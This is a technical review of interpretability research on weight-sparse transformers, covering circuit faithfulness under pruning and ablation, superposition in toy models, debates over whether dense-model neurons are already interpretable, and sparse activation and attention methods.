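The pruning algorithm doesn't change the remaining weights, but removing nodes can still produce a computation the full model doesn't perform. Suppose three nodes affect the choice between "he" and "she". Node *a* raises the score of the right word by 3 relative to the wrong one, *b* lowers it by 3, and *c* raises it by 3. Removing a node sets its contribution to zero.

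| Active nodes | Lead of the right word | Probability of the right word |
|---|---|---|
| *a*, *b*, *c* (full model) | 3 | 95% |
| *a* only | 3 | 95% |
| *b* and *c* | 0 | 50% |
| *a* and *b* | 0 | 50% |
| *a* and *c* | 6 | 99.8% |

Node *a* alone performs as well as the full model, and removing it leaves the full model guessing. It therefore passes both of OpenAI's checks, although *b* and *c* have equally large effects. If the model had only *a* and *b*, their contributions would cancel and it would score the two words equally. Deleting *b* and keeping *a* would make it score one word higher, which may be how pruning solved the nonsense task.

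A large network contains a huge number of such combinations. Drori points to earlier work in which similar methods searched networks with random weights and found subnetworks that performed well on vision tasks. Those networks had learned nothing, so the ability must have come from the search over masks.

Once pruning has removed most of the other nodes, a few nodes that contribute little in the full model can decide the answer, partly because the normalisation before the final scores divides the residual stream by its length. Suppose the stream has a length of 10 in the full model, and the component that favours the right answer is 1. Normalisation reduces that component to 0.1. If pruning halves the component to 0.5 but reduces the stream's length to 1, the component after normalisation is 0.5, five times as large as before.

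Drori found that the stream was indeed smaller in pruned models. To prevent the rescaling, he recorded the numbers by which the full model divided its activations and used the same numbers in the pruned model. The circuits needed to reach a given loss became much larger, but not always more faithful. On same-gender prompts, freezing these numbers made the circuits more faithful in a model with 3,072 residual channels but less faithful in one with 1,024. Drori tuned the pruning settings once for each model and task and reused them for all 100 runs, so the difference may partly reflect lucky or unlucky settings.

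### How far the criticism reaches

Drori did not test OpenAI's own circuits, and he usually set removed nodes to zero rather than to their average value. When he used averages, which he thought might be more faithful, even the circuit for matching a pronoun to a name needed about 100 nodes. A commenter on the post who appears to be from OpenAI's team called the evidence of changed nodes and attention patterns "very crisp". But the commenter was surprised that setting nodes to zero gave smaller circuits, since their own experiments generally found the opposite. The two sets of models differ in size and training data, and the disagreement remains unexplained.

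Some of OpenAI's circuits also have support beyond the two basic checks. For example, the researchers used the bracket circuit to predict some of the model's failures. The 17 circuits they did not interpret by hand have no comparable support.

Drori's criticism applies to the pruning algorithm and has little bearing on whether sparse training makes models easier to understand. Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim studied that question without pruned circuits, by deleting single weights from otherwise complete models. They compared one of Drori's sparse models with its dense counterpart, which was trained on the same stories. They found short rules that reliably described when a weight mattered for 9.6% of the nonzero weights in the sparse model and 1.5% of those in the dense one. This is evidence that sparse training helps, although deleting one weight at a time can miss functions that other weights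 can take over.

Circuits extracted by other methods can have similar problems. Drori expected attribution graphs, which trace how strongly components influence one another on a particular prompt, to be more faithful than his circuits. Researchers often build these graphs with cross-layer transcoders, substitute networks with sparse activations. *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* found that, in a toy model with a known mechanism, the transcoders could replace a multi-step computation with a sum of one-step shortcuts that gave the same answers.

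### Random and adversarial ablation

Another remedy is to test a circuit with some of the removed nodes put back. If S is the set of nodes in the circuit and R is any subset of the others, a faithful circuit should satisfy

output of S and R together ≈ output of the full model, for every R

OpenAI's sufficiency check covers only the case where R is empty. In the example with three nodes, restoring *b* alone would show that *a* is not a complete explanation. With 20 nodes outside the circuit, there are more than a million subsets. Researchers can either try random ones to test whether the circuit usually still works (random ablation), or use an optimiser to look for the most damaging one (adversarial ablation).

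In *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026) applied both tests to a dense language model with 67 million parameters. They divided its weight matrices into about 10,000 simple components, then looked for those needed to predict "her" after "The princess lost". The full model gave "her" a probability of 0.586. The table shows the probability that each of two circuits gave "her", depending on what happened to the components outside the circuit.

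| Circuit | All others removed | Random ablation | Adversarial ablation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 components | 0.895 | 0.969 | below 0.0005 |
| 150 components | 1.000 | 0.999 | 0.443 |

The researchers found the smaller circuit without random or adversarial ablation. It includes important parts of the model's computation. One path carries the information that a princess is female, and another uses the verb "lost" to predict a pronoun. Both closely match the strongest paths in the larger circuit. But the smaller circuit leaves out components that suppress other predictions, so it works only while the components favouring those predictions are also missing. The high probability it gave the correct answer was a warning sign, because a faithful circuit should not perform much better than the full model.

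Selecting a circuit with random ablation was not enough to correct this. The resulting circuit had 14 components, but its probability for "her" also fell below 0.0005 under adversarial ablation.

Bushnaq and colleagues also studied how the model closes an angle bracket. Removing the relevant components of one attention layer from the full model lowered the probability of the correct bracket from 0.547 to 0.015. Removing them from the circuit left the probability close to 1 when everything outside the circuit was missing too, so the usual test would have suggested that this layer was unnecessary. Under adversarial ablation, the probability fell to 0.021.

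An adversary with too much freedom can also make a good explanation fail by combining small, random effects that would almost never matter in practice. Requiring the adversary to choose a single set of ablations for a whole batch of inputs can limit this, because it then cannot exploit the noise in each input. Bushnaq and colleagues have no satisfactory answer to how much robustness to require. Their set of components was somewhat robust to 20 steps of adversarial optimisation, but after 320 steps its outputs barely resembled the full model's.

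### Choosing a test of faithfulness

Researchers can also check whether an ablation method makes irrelevant parts look useful. *Optimal ablation for interpretability* (2024) compared optimised circuits with random ones. On a task like Drori's second one, the optimised circuits had losses between 0.18 and 1.78, depending on the type of ablation, and the random circuits between 2.7 and 6.5. This shows that the replacement values alone did not produce the behaviour, but not what a search over masks could produce, which Drori's nonsense task tests more directly.

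The choice of replacement value can change which circuit looks better. *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust* (2024) argues that this choice also helps define the circuit's task. For example, if removed nodes keep their usual information about a token's position, the circuit doesn't have to account for how the model computes that position.

Geng, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?*, tested how often a standard faithfulness score favours the worse of two equally large circuits. The score measures how closely a circuit's output probabilities match the full model's. They judged the circuits by how often their answers to new prompts matched the full model's or, on one task, were correct. For circuits from four automated search methods, the score favoured the worse circuit in 13.2% to 24.4% of pairs. These rates come from tests that replaced removed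 activations with ones from other prompts.

In a separate experiment with deliberately altered circuits, neither zeros nor averages were consistently better. On a task about completing a range of years, the worse of two altered circuits got the better score in 53.4% of pairs with zeros and 6.2% with averages. On a task about identifying people in a sentence, the researchers compared altered circuits with a previously published one. The worse circuit got the better score in 3.9% of these pairs with zeros and 33.9% with averages.

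Geng and colleagues attribute part of the problem to the way a circuit's inputs change when the rest of the network is missing. Restoring some of the original signals reversed 96 of 100 wrong choices selected for this test. However, they measured behaviour while replacing activations with ones from other prompts, so their standard for a good circuit also depends on a form of ablation.

*Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) points out that an average score can also hide failures on individual inputs. The choice of inputs matters too. Drori's pruned circuits did well on average on the prompts used to find them, and only testing on same-gender prompts revealed that many had the wrong rule.

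Drori suggests choosing a good measure of faithfulness, changing the pruning algorithm so that its circuits score well on that measure, and repeating OpenAI's comparison. Requiring circuits to be more faithful would probably make them larger in both sparse and dense models, so the sixteenfold difference in size could shrink or grow.

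## Whether sparse weights stop neurons from mixing concepts

Even a faithful circuit is hard to read if its nodes respond to several unrelated concepts. Gao and colleagues expected sparse training to help, because a neuron with few connections is less able to spread a concept over many residual channels. Limiting the number of weights directly restricts the spreading of one concept over many neurons, but it does not directly keep a neuron from responding to several concepts.

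### Five features in two dimensions

*Toy Models of Superposition* uses a network small enough to show the difference. It compresses n features into a smaller number of hidden neurons and then tries to recover them:

h = Wx

x′ = ReLU(Wᵀh + b)

Here x lists the values of the features, h holds the activations of the hidden neurons, and x′ is the reconstruction. W has a row for each neuron and a column for each feature. The column Wᵢ is the direction that represents feature i, and the decoder uses the same weights as the encoder. Training minimises the average of

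Σᵢ Iᵢ(xᵢ − xᵢ′)²

where Iᵢ is the importance of feature i.

The researchers trained networks with five features and two hidden neurons, and varied how often the features were zero. When the features were rarely zero, the network gave the two most important ones perpendicular directions and dropped the other three. When each feature was zero 80% of the time, the network kept four, arranged in two opposite pairs. At 90% it kept all five, pointing to the corners of a pentagon. (Sparsity in this experiment is a property of the data. Nothing limited the number of nonzero weights.)

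Opposite pairs work well as long as the two features rarely occur together. Suppose W₁ = (1, 0), W₂ = (−1, 0) and the bias is zero. If only feature 1 is active, with a value of 1, the decoder computes 1 for feature 1 and −1 for feature 2. ReLU turns the −1 into 0, so the reconstruction is exact. If both features have a value of 1, they cancel and the decoder outputs 0 for both. If each feature is active 20% of the time, independently of the other, both are active on 4% of inputs.

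In the pentagon, neighbouring directions are 72° apart. If the first is (1, 0), the others are roughly (0.31, 0.95), (−0.81, 0.59), (−0.81, −0.59) and (0.31, −0.95). When only feature 1 is active, with a value of 1, the decoder computes 1, 0.31, −0.81, −0.81 and 0.31. ReLU removes the negative values but leaves two false signals of 0.31. Making every vector 20% longer and setting each bias to −0.45 removes the false signals, and a feature with a value of 1 still comes back as 0.99. But a feature with a value of 0.5 comes back as 0.27.

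Now suppose that W may have at most four nonzero weights. This rules out the pentagon, which needs at least nine. A direction has a zero weight only if it lies on an axis, and two directions can both lie on axes only if they are identical, 90° apart or 180° apart. Directions in a pentagon are 72° or 144° apart, so at most one of the ten weights is zero. Opposite pairs still fit, with features 1 and 2 at opposite ends of one axis and features 3 and 4 at opposite ends of the other, so each neuron carries two features.

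| Arrangement | Neurons | Nonzero weights | Features kept | Features per neuron |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One feature on each axis | 2 | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| Opposite pairs on the axes | 2 | 4 | 4 | 2 |
| Opposite pairs at 45° to the axes | 2 | 8 | 4 | 4 |
| Pentagon with one feature on an axis | 2 | 9 | 5 | 5 and 4 |
| One neuron for each feature | 5 | 5 | 5 | 1 |

The limit does reduce mixing in one way. Rotating all the directions by the same angle leaves the network's outputs unchanged, because they depend on W only through WᵀW. Without a limit on weights, pairs that lie on the axes therefore give the same training loss as pairs at 45°. With a limit of four nonzero weights, only the pairs on the axes are possible, and each neuron carries two features instead of four.

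The network needs more neurons to end the sharing without losing features. Five neurons can represent five features separately with five nonzero weights, fewer than the pentagon needs. This fits Gao and colleagues' result that widening a transformer while keeping the number of nonzero weights fixed improved the trade-off between loss and circuit size.

*Polysemanticity and Capacity in Neural Networks* (2022) makes the role of width more precise. It defines the capacity of a feature as the share of a dimension that the network devotes to it:

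Cᵢ = (Wᵢ · Wᵢ)² / Σⱼ (Wᵢ · Wⱼ)²

A feature whose direction is perpendicular to all the others has a capacity of 1. Each feature in an opposite pair has 1/2, and each feature in the pentagon has 1/2.5, or 0.4. The total is 2 in both cases, because the capacities can't add up to more than the number of dimensions. Setting weights to zero can change how the features divide this total but can't raise it.

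### Mixing without a shortage of neurons

Neurons can also mix features when there are enough neurons for each feature to have its own. The post *superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* distinguishes polysemanticity, where a neuron responds to several concepts, from superposition, which is one explanation for it. For example, a network could represent two features in two neurons by the directions (0.7, 0.7) and (0.7, −0.7). These are perpendicular, so the features don't interfere, but both neurons respond to both features. Sparse weights would help here, since giving each feature its own neuron reduces the number of nonzero weights from four to two.

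Sparse weights may not help if neurons mix concepts because of an accident of the starting weights. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026), a survey, describes work by Lecomte and colleagues (2024) on networks with at least as many neurons as features. Random starting weights can favour the same neuron for several features, and training then strengthens those connections. Noise or a penalty that encourages sparsity can preserve this mixing. Lecomte and colleagues derived this mechanism in simplified models and also observed it in trained ones.

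Training might not undo such an accident. For example, two features at opposite ends of a neuron cause no error unless both are active, so if they rarely occur together, separating them would reduce the loss very little, even with an unused neuron nearby.

If each of 100 features were assigned to one of 100 neurons at random, a given feature would have a 63% chance of sharing its neuron with another. With 1,000 neurons, the chance would still be 9%. *Towards Uncovering How Large Language Model Works* (2024) summarises the mathematical result as showing that a constant fraction of features share neurons, even when neurons outnumber features. Adding neurons therefore makes accidental sharing rarer, but a network may need far more neurons than features to avoid it.

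Finding a polysemantic neuron therefore does not show why it is polysemantic. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* points out that demonstrating superposition requires recovering more features from a layer than the layer has dimensions. Labels for individual neurons can't show that a layer has this many features.

### Single weights in trained transformers

Some nodes in Gao and colleagues' sparse transformers remain polysemantic, as the toy example suggests they would in a model with few connections but only thousands of channels.

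Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim made the most systematic comparison of sparse and dense transformers, although they tested weights rather than neurons. They deleted one weight at a time and had a language model write rules for where that weight matters. To score each rule, they restored the weight only where the rule applied, and then only where it didn't.

In OpenAI's sparse model, for instance, deleting one weight raised the loss by 0.00042 per token. The rule for this weight was that it matters at the words "import" and "from". Restoring the weight only at those words undid the whole rise, and restoring it everywhere else undid none of it, so the rule scored about 1. A rule that covered every token would also score 1 without explaining anything, so the researchers rejected rules that covered more than half the text.

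The language model wrote about 100 candidate rules for each weight, so the best one could have scored well by luck. To check for this, the researchers split the text into 12 slices. They used one to write and choose the rule, one for a single test on new text, and the other ten for a stricter test. A weight passed the stricter test if its average score over the ten slices was at least 0.75 and clearly above a baseline for uninterpretable weights, given how much the score varied between slices.

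| Model | Passed on the original text | Passed on one new slice | Passed the stricter test |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's sparse model | 37.3% | 35.3% | 15.0% |
| Drori's sparse model | 21.4% | 17.2% | 9.6% |
| Drori's dense model | 13.2% | 9.0% | 1.5% |
| Pythia-70m (dense) | 12.0% | 5.0% | 0.4% |

Drori's two models provide the fairest comparison because they have the same architecture and training text. The sparse model's rate was only 1.6 times the dense model's on the original text, but more than six times as high on the stricter test. In the sparse models, 85–90% of the variation in scores reflected lasting differences between weights, compared with 47% in Pythia-70m, where the score depended heavily on which text the researchers used.

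The paper's abstract gives a higher range, 12 to 31% of weights, which does not match any column of these results. It may refer to weights with a large effect on the loss. The introduction gives a rate of up to 20–30% for those weights in the sparse models, and according to the results section, about a quarter pass the stricter test. For a typical nonzero weight, the appropriate figures are 15% and 9.6%. Changing the language model moved the pass rates by up to about 30 percentage points, though the four transformers stayed in the same order.

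These rates may underestimate how many weights have a clear role. The rules could refer only to nearby tokens, so they could not easily express conditions such as "inside an open string" or "about a person".

A neuron with a single clear meaning can have weights with different roles. One neuron in OpenAI's model is active mainly on numbers and has nine nonzero input weights. Separate rules describe these weights, including rules for one-digit, two-digit and three-digit numbers. In Drori's sparse model, a neuron for speech verbs has some inputs that activate it on those verbs and others that suppress it on verbs about thinking.

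Pass rates for single weights partly measure how concentrated a model's computation is. A dense model spreads its computation over many more weights, so deleting one usually has a tiny effect, and the dense models had hardly any weights with a large effect on the loss. Their low pass rates therefore do not show that their neurons lack clear roles.

### The claim that dense models are already legible

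In October 2026, Nick Cammarata of the interpretability company Goodfire argued in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that most neurons in dense models already have one clear meaning. If he is right, there is less need for sparse training. Cammarata had earlier helped find some of the best-known examples of polysemantic neurons, which he now thinks he and others misread.

One of these examples is a neuron in the image classifier InceptionV1 that responds to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. According to the news summary *Goodfire researcher's 26,000-word post claims AI models may be easier to understand* (2026), Cammarata found that the neuron detects a V shape common to both. In another example, a car feature appeared to spread into a set of dog neurons. Researchers had interpreted this as superposition, which implies that later neurons recover the car feature from the combination,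 but Cammarata reports that none do.

He also retrained InceptionV1 at the same size and on the same data, adding architectural improvements that others had developed since its release to help deep layers learn. Hardly any neurons in the original's last layer were easy to interpret, compared with 99–100% in the new version. He trained versions across a 300-fold range of sizes and found them easy to interpret at every size. In smaller networks, a single neuron responded to many kinds of car, while larger networks had separate neurons for specific cars.

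In the toy model, a network with too few neurons drops features or packs unrelated ones together, whereas Cammarata's image classifiers merge related features into broader concepts. If large networks generally merge related features when they have too few neurons, widening a sparse transformer would give its neurons narrower meanings, but there would have been little mixing of unrelated features to remove.

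Cammarata's evidence on language models comes from a preliminary audit of Qwen3-32B, a dense model. A neuron's activation in this model can be positive or negative, and he counts each sign, or pole, separately. He estimates that about 90% of poles have one main job, 7% have two related jobs, and 2–4% are not yet understood. In 2023, an automated project that he had started at OpenAI found only about 1.7% of neurons interpretable by its most generous measure. He attributes the difference to better tools and newer models.

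He argues that many apparent mixtures are related meanings that a neuron acquires one after another during training. One neuron first detected "iy", then "diy", and finally "do it yourself", which doesn't contain the original string "iy".

As Cammarata acknowledges, the 90% figure depends on several choices, including how strong an activation must be to count and how broadly one defines a single job. For example, one neuron responds strongly to the Titanic and weakly to other voyages and to steam engines. These could count as one concept or three.

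Counting poles separately also hides cases where two features share a neuron by using opposite poles. In the two-dimensional example with opposite pairs, each pole carries one feature, so every neuron would count as clean even though it carries two. Counting this way can be defended because later layers can distinguish positive from negative activations, but the result isn't comparable with a count of concepts per neuron.

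### Describing and predicting neurons

In *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, a companion paper from Goodfire, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) tested the claim more formally on Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model. For each token, they first set the weakest 92.2% of activations in the chosen experts to zero. This raised the loss by only 2.9%, so most of what a neuron contributes comes from its strong activations.

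They then traced which earlier neurons activate each neuron and how later ones use its output, and grouped the results into "modes". Most neurons had either one mode or one that mattered far more than the rest. This changes the definition of a clean neuron, because a neuron that activates on two unrelated texts can still count as clean if the network uses it in the same way on both. Tigges and colleagues concede that some neurons are still polysemantic.

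Their third test used AI agents to write a short description of each neuron. With only this description, a language model performed three tasks:

- It identified whether the neuron would be active in a passage, with 95% accuracy when the alternatives were random text.
- It estimated the neuron's activation token by token where the neuron was strongly active. Using these estimates repaired 73% of the repairable damage from removing the neuron.
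- It wrote text that activated neurons more strongly than anything in a sample of 10 billion tokens.

The first result is the least impressive because even a vague description can rule out most random passages. The second is more informative because the estimates have to be good enough for the rest of the model to use. But it covers only strong activations, and the remaining 27% shows that the descriptions are incomplete.

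*Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) reaches a compatible conclusion by examining what a neuron adds to the residual stream as well as what activates it. One neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct is active on prompts about two seemingly unrelated subjects, the password-cracking tool John the Ripper and the author of the fourth Gospel, but it adds the token "John" in both cases. Neurons added two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or less of the sampled cases. Because this measure counts only concepts added at the same time, a neuron that adds one concept when positive and another when negative would not count as mixed.

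### What the critics dispute

Several researchers think Cammarata's essay goes too far. According to the news summary, Chris Potts of Stanford called it little more than a hunch. Jacob Hilton of ARC said that researchers understand less than 0.01% of the inner workings of the best models. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind found the work interesting but did not think it significantly changed the overall outlook for interpretability. Hilton's objection could hold even if most neurons have clear meanings, because someone could know what every neuron responds to and still not know how the neurons produce an answer together. Cammarata himself considers it an open question how much combinations of neurons matter.

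*LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) tested how far the sparsity result extends, using 23 open models. It measured how many neurons each model had to keep per token to limit the rise in loss to the same 2.9%. In the Gemma 3 family, the share fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest. But the largest has 36 times as many neurons, so the number needed rose from about 14,000 to 286,000. The number also rose with size in the three other dense families. Even if every neuron had a clear label, 286,000 labels would be far too many for a person to read to explain one token.

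They also question the figure for Goodfire's own model. The test left one expert untouched because it is active for every token. With that expert included, the model kept about 18% of its active neurons instead of 7.8%. Ranking all of these neurons together lowered the required share to 12%. They have not yet tested Cammarata's 90% estimate.

Linsefors (2026), in *I don't expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, expects models to pack extra features into the residual stream, where compression is needed much more, but not into the MLP neurons, because doing both would cause too much interference. She also notes that when Bushnaq and colleagues divided a model's weights into components, they found fewer active components than neurons in the MLP layers.

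If Linsefors is right, clear neurons and unclear weights can exist in the same model. Suppose the residual stream has two channels and represents five features as a pentagon. A neuron could detect feature 2, whose direction is (0.31, 0.95), by computing

ReLU(0.31h₁ + 0.95h₂ − 0.31)

The neuron's activation is 0.69 when feature 2 alone is present with a value of 1, and zero when any of the other four features is present alone. The neuron has one meaning, but each of the two channels it reads carries at least four features, so neither weight has a simple interpretation by itself. This could help explain why so few single weights in dense models pass Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim's test while Goodfire's researchers find most neurons interpretable, though the two groups also studied very different models.

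In that case, sparse weights would mainly help us understand the connections. Even if we know which concept a neuron in a dense network detects, we still have to work out how that concept is computed from thousands of shared channels. When a neuron can use only a few channels, the meaning of each one matters more, and some of the channels in OpenAI's string circuit are interpretable.

### A language model that reads raw weights

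How legible a network's weights are also depends on who reads them. *Sparks of Weight-Space Programming* (Takehi, Teoh et al., November 2026) reported that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra could read a small network's 17,253 weights and identify the game it had learned, without running any code. The test used four networks, trained by reinforcement learning on simplified versions of Breakout, Pong, Pac-Man and Freeway. For one of them, GPT-6 Astra named Breakout with 99% confidence.

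The result does not require the largest models. Willison (2026), in *Qwen 3.8 27B on my laptop can interpret model weights, too*, repeated the test on three of the games with a model small enough to run on a laptop. The model named all three correctly, with stated confidence between 72% and 88%, after 46 to 65 minutes on each.

However, the task is easier than it sounds because, as Goedecke (2026) points out in *LLMs are not superhuman at reading and writing neural network weights*, the network's inputs came with labels such as "agent" and "moving objects" for every cell of the game's grid. The grid has 100 cells and five types of input, and the first layer has 32 neurons, so 16,000 of the 17,253 weights connect directly to a labelled input. Goedecke plotted the size of these weights as a heatmap, which shows the player's row at the bottom of Breakout and the maze in Pac-Man. He thinks a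 person could recognise at least three of the games.

Takehi and colleagues also had Astra edit a language model, Qwen3.5-0.8B, that tended to get stuck in loops during long calculations. Changing 0.016% of its weights raised its score on a mathematics test from 7.9% to 48.1%. In this case Astra could run code, and it did not rely only on reading the weights. Goedecke says it compared texts with and without loops, measured which weights contributed to the difference, and reduced them, which is what a competent researcher would have tried.

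*Weight-Space Programming* (Maier, 2026) adds that the report's eight experiments vary in strength, from thousands of trials to three or four correct answers on toy problems. The game test also covers only what a network does, whereas explaining a circuit means working out how the network does it. A fairer test of whether sparse weights help readers explain circuits would use sparse and dense networks trained on the same task, remove the labels from the inputs, and ask readers to predict the networks' mistakes.

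## Sparse activations and sparse connections as alternatives to sparse weights

If most features in a dense model have clear meanings, the connections between them are the main obstacle to understanding it. Training with sparse weights limits these connections directly, but it takes 100 to 1,000 times as much compute. Several methods that take less compute make something other than the weights sparse, and they differ in how much they simplify the connections.

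### Four features and three kinds of sparsity

Leo Gao's distinction between activation sparsity, circuit sparsity (few connections between features) and weight sparsity is easiest to see in a small example.

Suppose that a layer has four features, which detect French, German, Python and Java text, and that usually only one is active at a time. Each feature writes to the residual stream in its own direction. The next layer has four matching features, which read from the stream in the same directions. The connection from feature j to feature i is

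Cᵢⱼ = rᵢ · wⱼ

where wⱼ is the direction in which j writes and rᵢ is the direction that i reads. The activation of feature i is then ReLU(Σⱼ Cᵢⱼxⱼ).

If the stream has only three channels, the four directions can point to the corners of a tetrahedron, two of which are (1, 1, 1)/√3 and (1, −1, −1)/√3. Each feature then has a connection of 1 to its counterpart and −1/3 to each of the other three. When only the French feature is active, with a value of 1, its counterpart receives 1 and the others receive −1/3, which ReLU turns into zero. The activations are sparse, but all 16 connections are nonzero, and twelve of them are interference weights. These don't affect the output on text in one language, but if French and German appear together, they reduce both signals from 1 to 2/3.

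With a fourth channel, all four directions can be perpendicular, which removes the interference. The weights can still all be nonzero if the directions are not aligned with the channels, as with (½, ½, ½, ½) and (½, ½, −½, −½).

| Directions | Channels | Features usually active per layer | Nonzero connections | Nonzero weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Corners of a tetrahedron | 3 | 1 of 4 | 16 of 16 | 24 of 24 |
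| Perpendicular, at an angle to the channels | 4 | 1 of 4 | 4 of 16 | 32 of 32 |
| One channel per feature | 4 | 1 of 4 | 4 of 16 | 8 of 32 |

### Finding or training sparse activations

A sparse autoencoder looks for sparsely active features in a model that already exists. It converts the model's activations x into a longer list of features s, and then tries to reconstruct x:

s = ReLU(W_enc x + b_enc)

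x̂ = W_dec s + b_dec

Training minimises

‖x − x̂‖² + λ Σ sᵢ

The first term preserves the information in x, and the second is an L1 penalty that pushes most features to zero. Another version has no penalty and keeps only the k largest features. For a model with 1,000 channels, the autoencoder might have 32,000 features, with 32 active on each token.

Farnik, Lawson and colleagues write in *Jacobian Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) that human ratings and automated scores suggest sparse autoencoder features match concepts much more often than neurons do. But the training objective rewards features for being rarely active, whether or not the model uses them as steps in a computation. One result is feature absorption, where a feature for words that begin with S, for example, might stay inactive on "short" because a feature for that word already covers it. Farnik and colleagues also cite evidence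 that autoencoders get about the same automated scores on transformers with random weights, so features can look readable even when the model has learned nothing.

Researchers can instead train a model to have sparse activations. In 2022, Anthropic researchers did this with softmax linear units, which replace the usual activation function in an MLP layer with

x × softmax(x)

Softmax turns a list of numbers into proportions, with a disproportionately large share for the largest number. Multiplying each input by its proportion turns (4, 1, 1, 0) into about (3.58, 0.04, 0.04, 0), so a strongly active neuron suppresses the others. This suppression made more neurons interpretable but hurt performance, which the researchers restored by normalising the layer's output. Normalisation can undo the suppression, however. The inputs (1, −1, 1, −1) shrink to about (0.44, −0.06, 0.44, −0.06), but subtracting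 the average and dividing by the standard deviation restores the original pattern. The model can therefore still spread features over many weakly active neurons, where they are harder to notice.

### Why readable features can have unreadable connections

*Transcoders find interpretable LLM feature circuits* explains that autoencoder features usually combine a very large number of neurons, so tracing one feature through an MLP layer can involve most of the layer. Farnik and colleagues compare this to reading a computer program, where a person can follow a function with five arguments but probably not one with 32,000, even if the arguments are well named.

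A transcoder replaces the MLP layer with a wider one that produces similar outputs but has few units active at a time. The direct connections between these units and the rest of the model are products of weight matrices, called virtual weights, like the Cᵢⱼ above. Because many features share a few hundred or thousand channels, most virtual weights are nonzero, and some are interference.

Turner, Wu and Batson of Anthropic measured this interference in a one-layer transformer with 256 residual channels and 2.9 million parameters (*Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*, Transformer Circuits Thread, August 2026). They trained a transcoder with 4,096 features and computed the virtual weights between tokens, positions, features and outputs. These 331 million virtual weights outnumber the model's parameters by more than 100 to 1.

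For example, the model correctly predicts "E" after "IN" in the word "ACETYLCHOLINE". The largest virtual weight directly from "IN" to an output favours "utions", which never follows "IN" in the training data, but other parts of the model outweigh its effect.

### Scoring virtual weights

The researchers gave each weight two scores. Effectiveness estimates how much the weight changes the model's output probabilities. For a weight w that leads directly to the score of an output token, it is

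effectiveness = ½w² × average of s²p(1 − p)

where s is the activation of the weight's source and p is the probability the model gives the token. Suppose s is 1. A weight of 2 towards a token with a probability of 0.001 scores about 0.002, while a weight of 0.5 towards a token with a probability of 0.5 scores 0.031. The second weight is a quarter of the size but about 16 times as effective.

Helpfulness is the average rise in loss when the researchers remove the weight. For the same kind of weight, the change on one token is

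log(1 − p(1 − e^(−sw))) + (sw if the favoured token is correct, otherwise 0)

With w = 2, s = 1 and p = 0.1, removing the weight lowers the loss by 0.09 if the favoured token is wrong and raises it by 1.91 if that token is right. A single weight often helps on some tokens and hurts on others, so measuring its average effect takes a lot of data. The researchers used a billion tokens and measured only samples of the weights. In an earlier toy model with a known circuit, a weight's effect on the loss had predicted whether the weight belonged to that circuit.

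A weight's size did not reliably indicate its effect. The weight from "IN" to "utions" was harmful, and about 1,000 times less effective than the most effective weights from "IN". But for a feature that responds to Chinese text, the largest weights were helpful. For a feature that is active on line breaks, the largest positive weights come from token positions. Reading those weights alone would be misleading, because position also affects the feature through attention, and the two effects nearly cancel.

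Effectiveness was a better, though imperfect, guide to whether a weight was helpful or harmful. The most effective weights were almost all helpful, and in each group, the most effective helpful weight scored at least ten times as high as any harmful one. Moderately effective weights were a mix of helpful and harmful.

Removing the least effective 70% of virtual weights raised the loss by only 0.01, and removing 85% raised it by 0.07. Removing 85% still leaves about 50 million virtual weights to explain a model with 2.9 million parameters. The model performed much worse when the researchers kept only 1% of the virtual weights, which is roughly the original number of parameters.

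A better score probably wouldn't help much. In a random sample, 47.6% of the weights were helpful on average, though some by too little to distinguish from zero. The researchers estimate that 2.43% of the weights account for 90% of the total helpfulness, but that is still about 8 million weights, and removing all the others at once could do more damage than expected from their individual scores. The researchers suspect the problem is the choice of features, since the connections in a model can be dense for one set of features and sparse for another. Some of their transcoder's features were also polysemantic.

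### Activation sparsity in weight-sparse models

In OpenAI's models, sparser weights also produced sparser activations. Values in the residual stream are rarely exactly zero, so Gao and colleagues measured the stream's kurtosis, which is high when a few values are much larger than the rest. If 100 channels are split evenly between 1 and −1, the kurtosis is 1. If one channel is 10 and the other 99 are zero, it is about 98. Kurtosis rose as they reduced the number of nonzero weights, although weight sparsity does not directly limit how many channels are active.

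These models set their smallest activations to zero. Zeroing more of them improved the trade-off between loss and circuit size up to a point, then made it worse. Sparse weights reportedly let the models keep more activations nonzero without the features becoming polysemantic, so the two kinds of sparsity partly substitute for each other.

### Removing attention links after pretraining

Training a sparse model from scratch may not be necessary. Draye, Lei and colleagues (2025), in *Intrinsically Interpretable Attention via Sparse Post-Training*, started with pretrained models and removed most of the links between tokens in their attention layers. Ordinary attention gives every available token a nonzero share, however small. Their version multiplies each share by a gate that is either 0 or 1:

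output at token i = Σⱼ Aᵢⱼ × shareᵢⱼ × valueⱼ

The gate Aᵢⱼ is 1 with a probability that depends on how well the query at token i matches the key at token j. If three tokens have attention shares of 0.90, 0.06 and 0.04 and only the first token's gate is 1, the head outputs 0.90 times the first token's value.

Training minimises the expected number of open gates while keeping the loss at or below a target. If the loss goes above the target, the algorithm puts more emphasis on prediction. If the loss falls below it, the algorithm closes more gates.

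The final models used 0.22% of the attention links in GPT-2 and 0.44% in OLMo-7B. Capability fell only slightly. The target losses for training were 3.50 for GPT-2, up from 3.48, and 2.29 for OLMo, up from 2.25, and both models finished within 0.01 of their targets. Training took 7 days for GPT-2 and 14 for OLMo, each on a single H100 GPU.

Draye and colleagues then looked for the smallest circuits that accounted for 90% of the models' preference for the right answer on several tasks. The sparse models needed 5.4 to 97 times fewer attention links and 1.4 to 4.5 times fewer heads. The reduction in heads is better evidence that training reorganised the computation, because the sparse models have hardly any links to count, which makes the reduction in links partly automatic. On a task of copying a sequence of letters, GPT-2 needed 61 heads before this training and 9 after.

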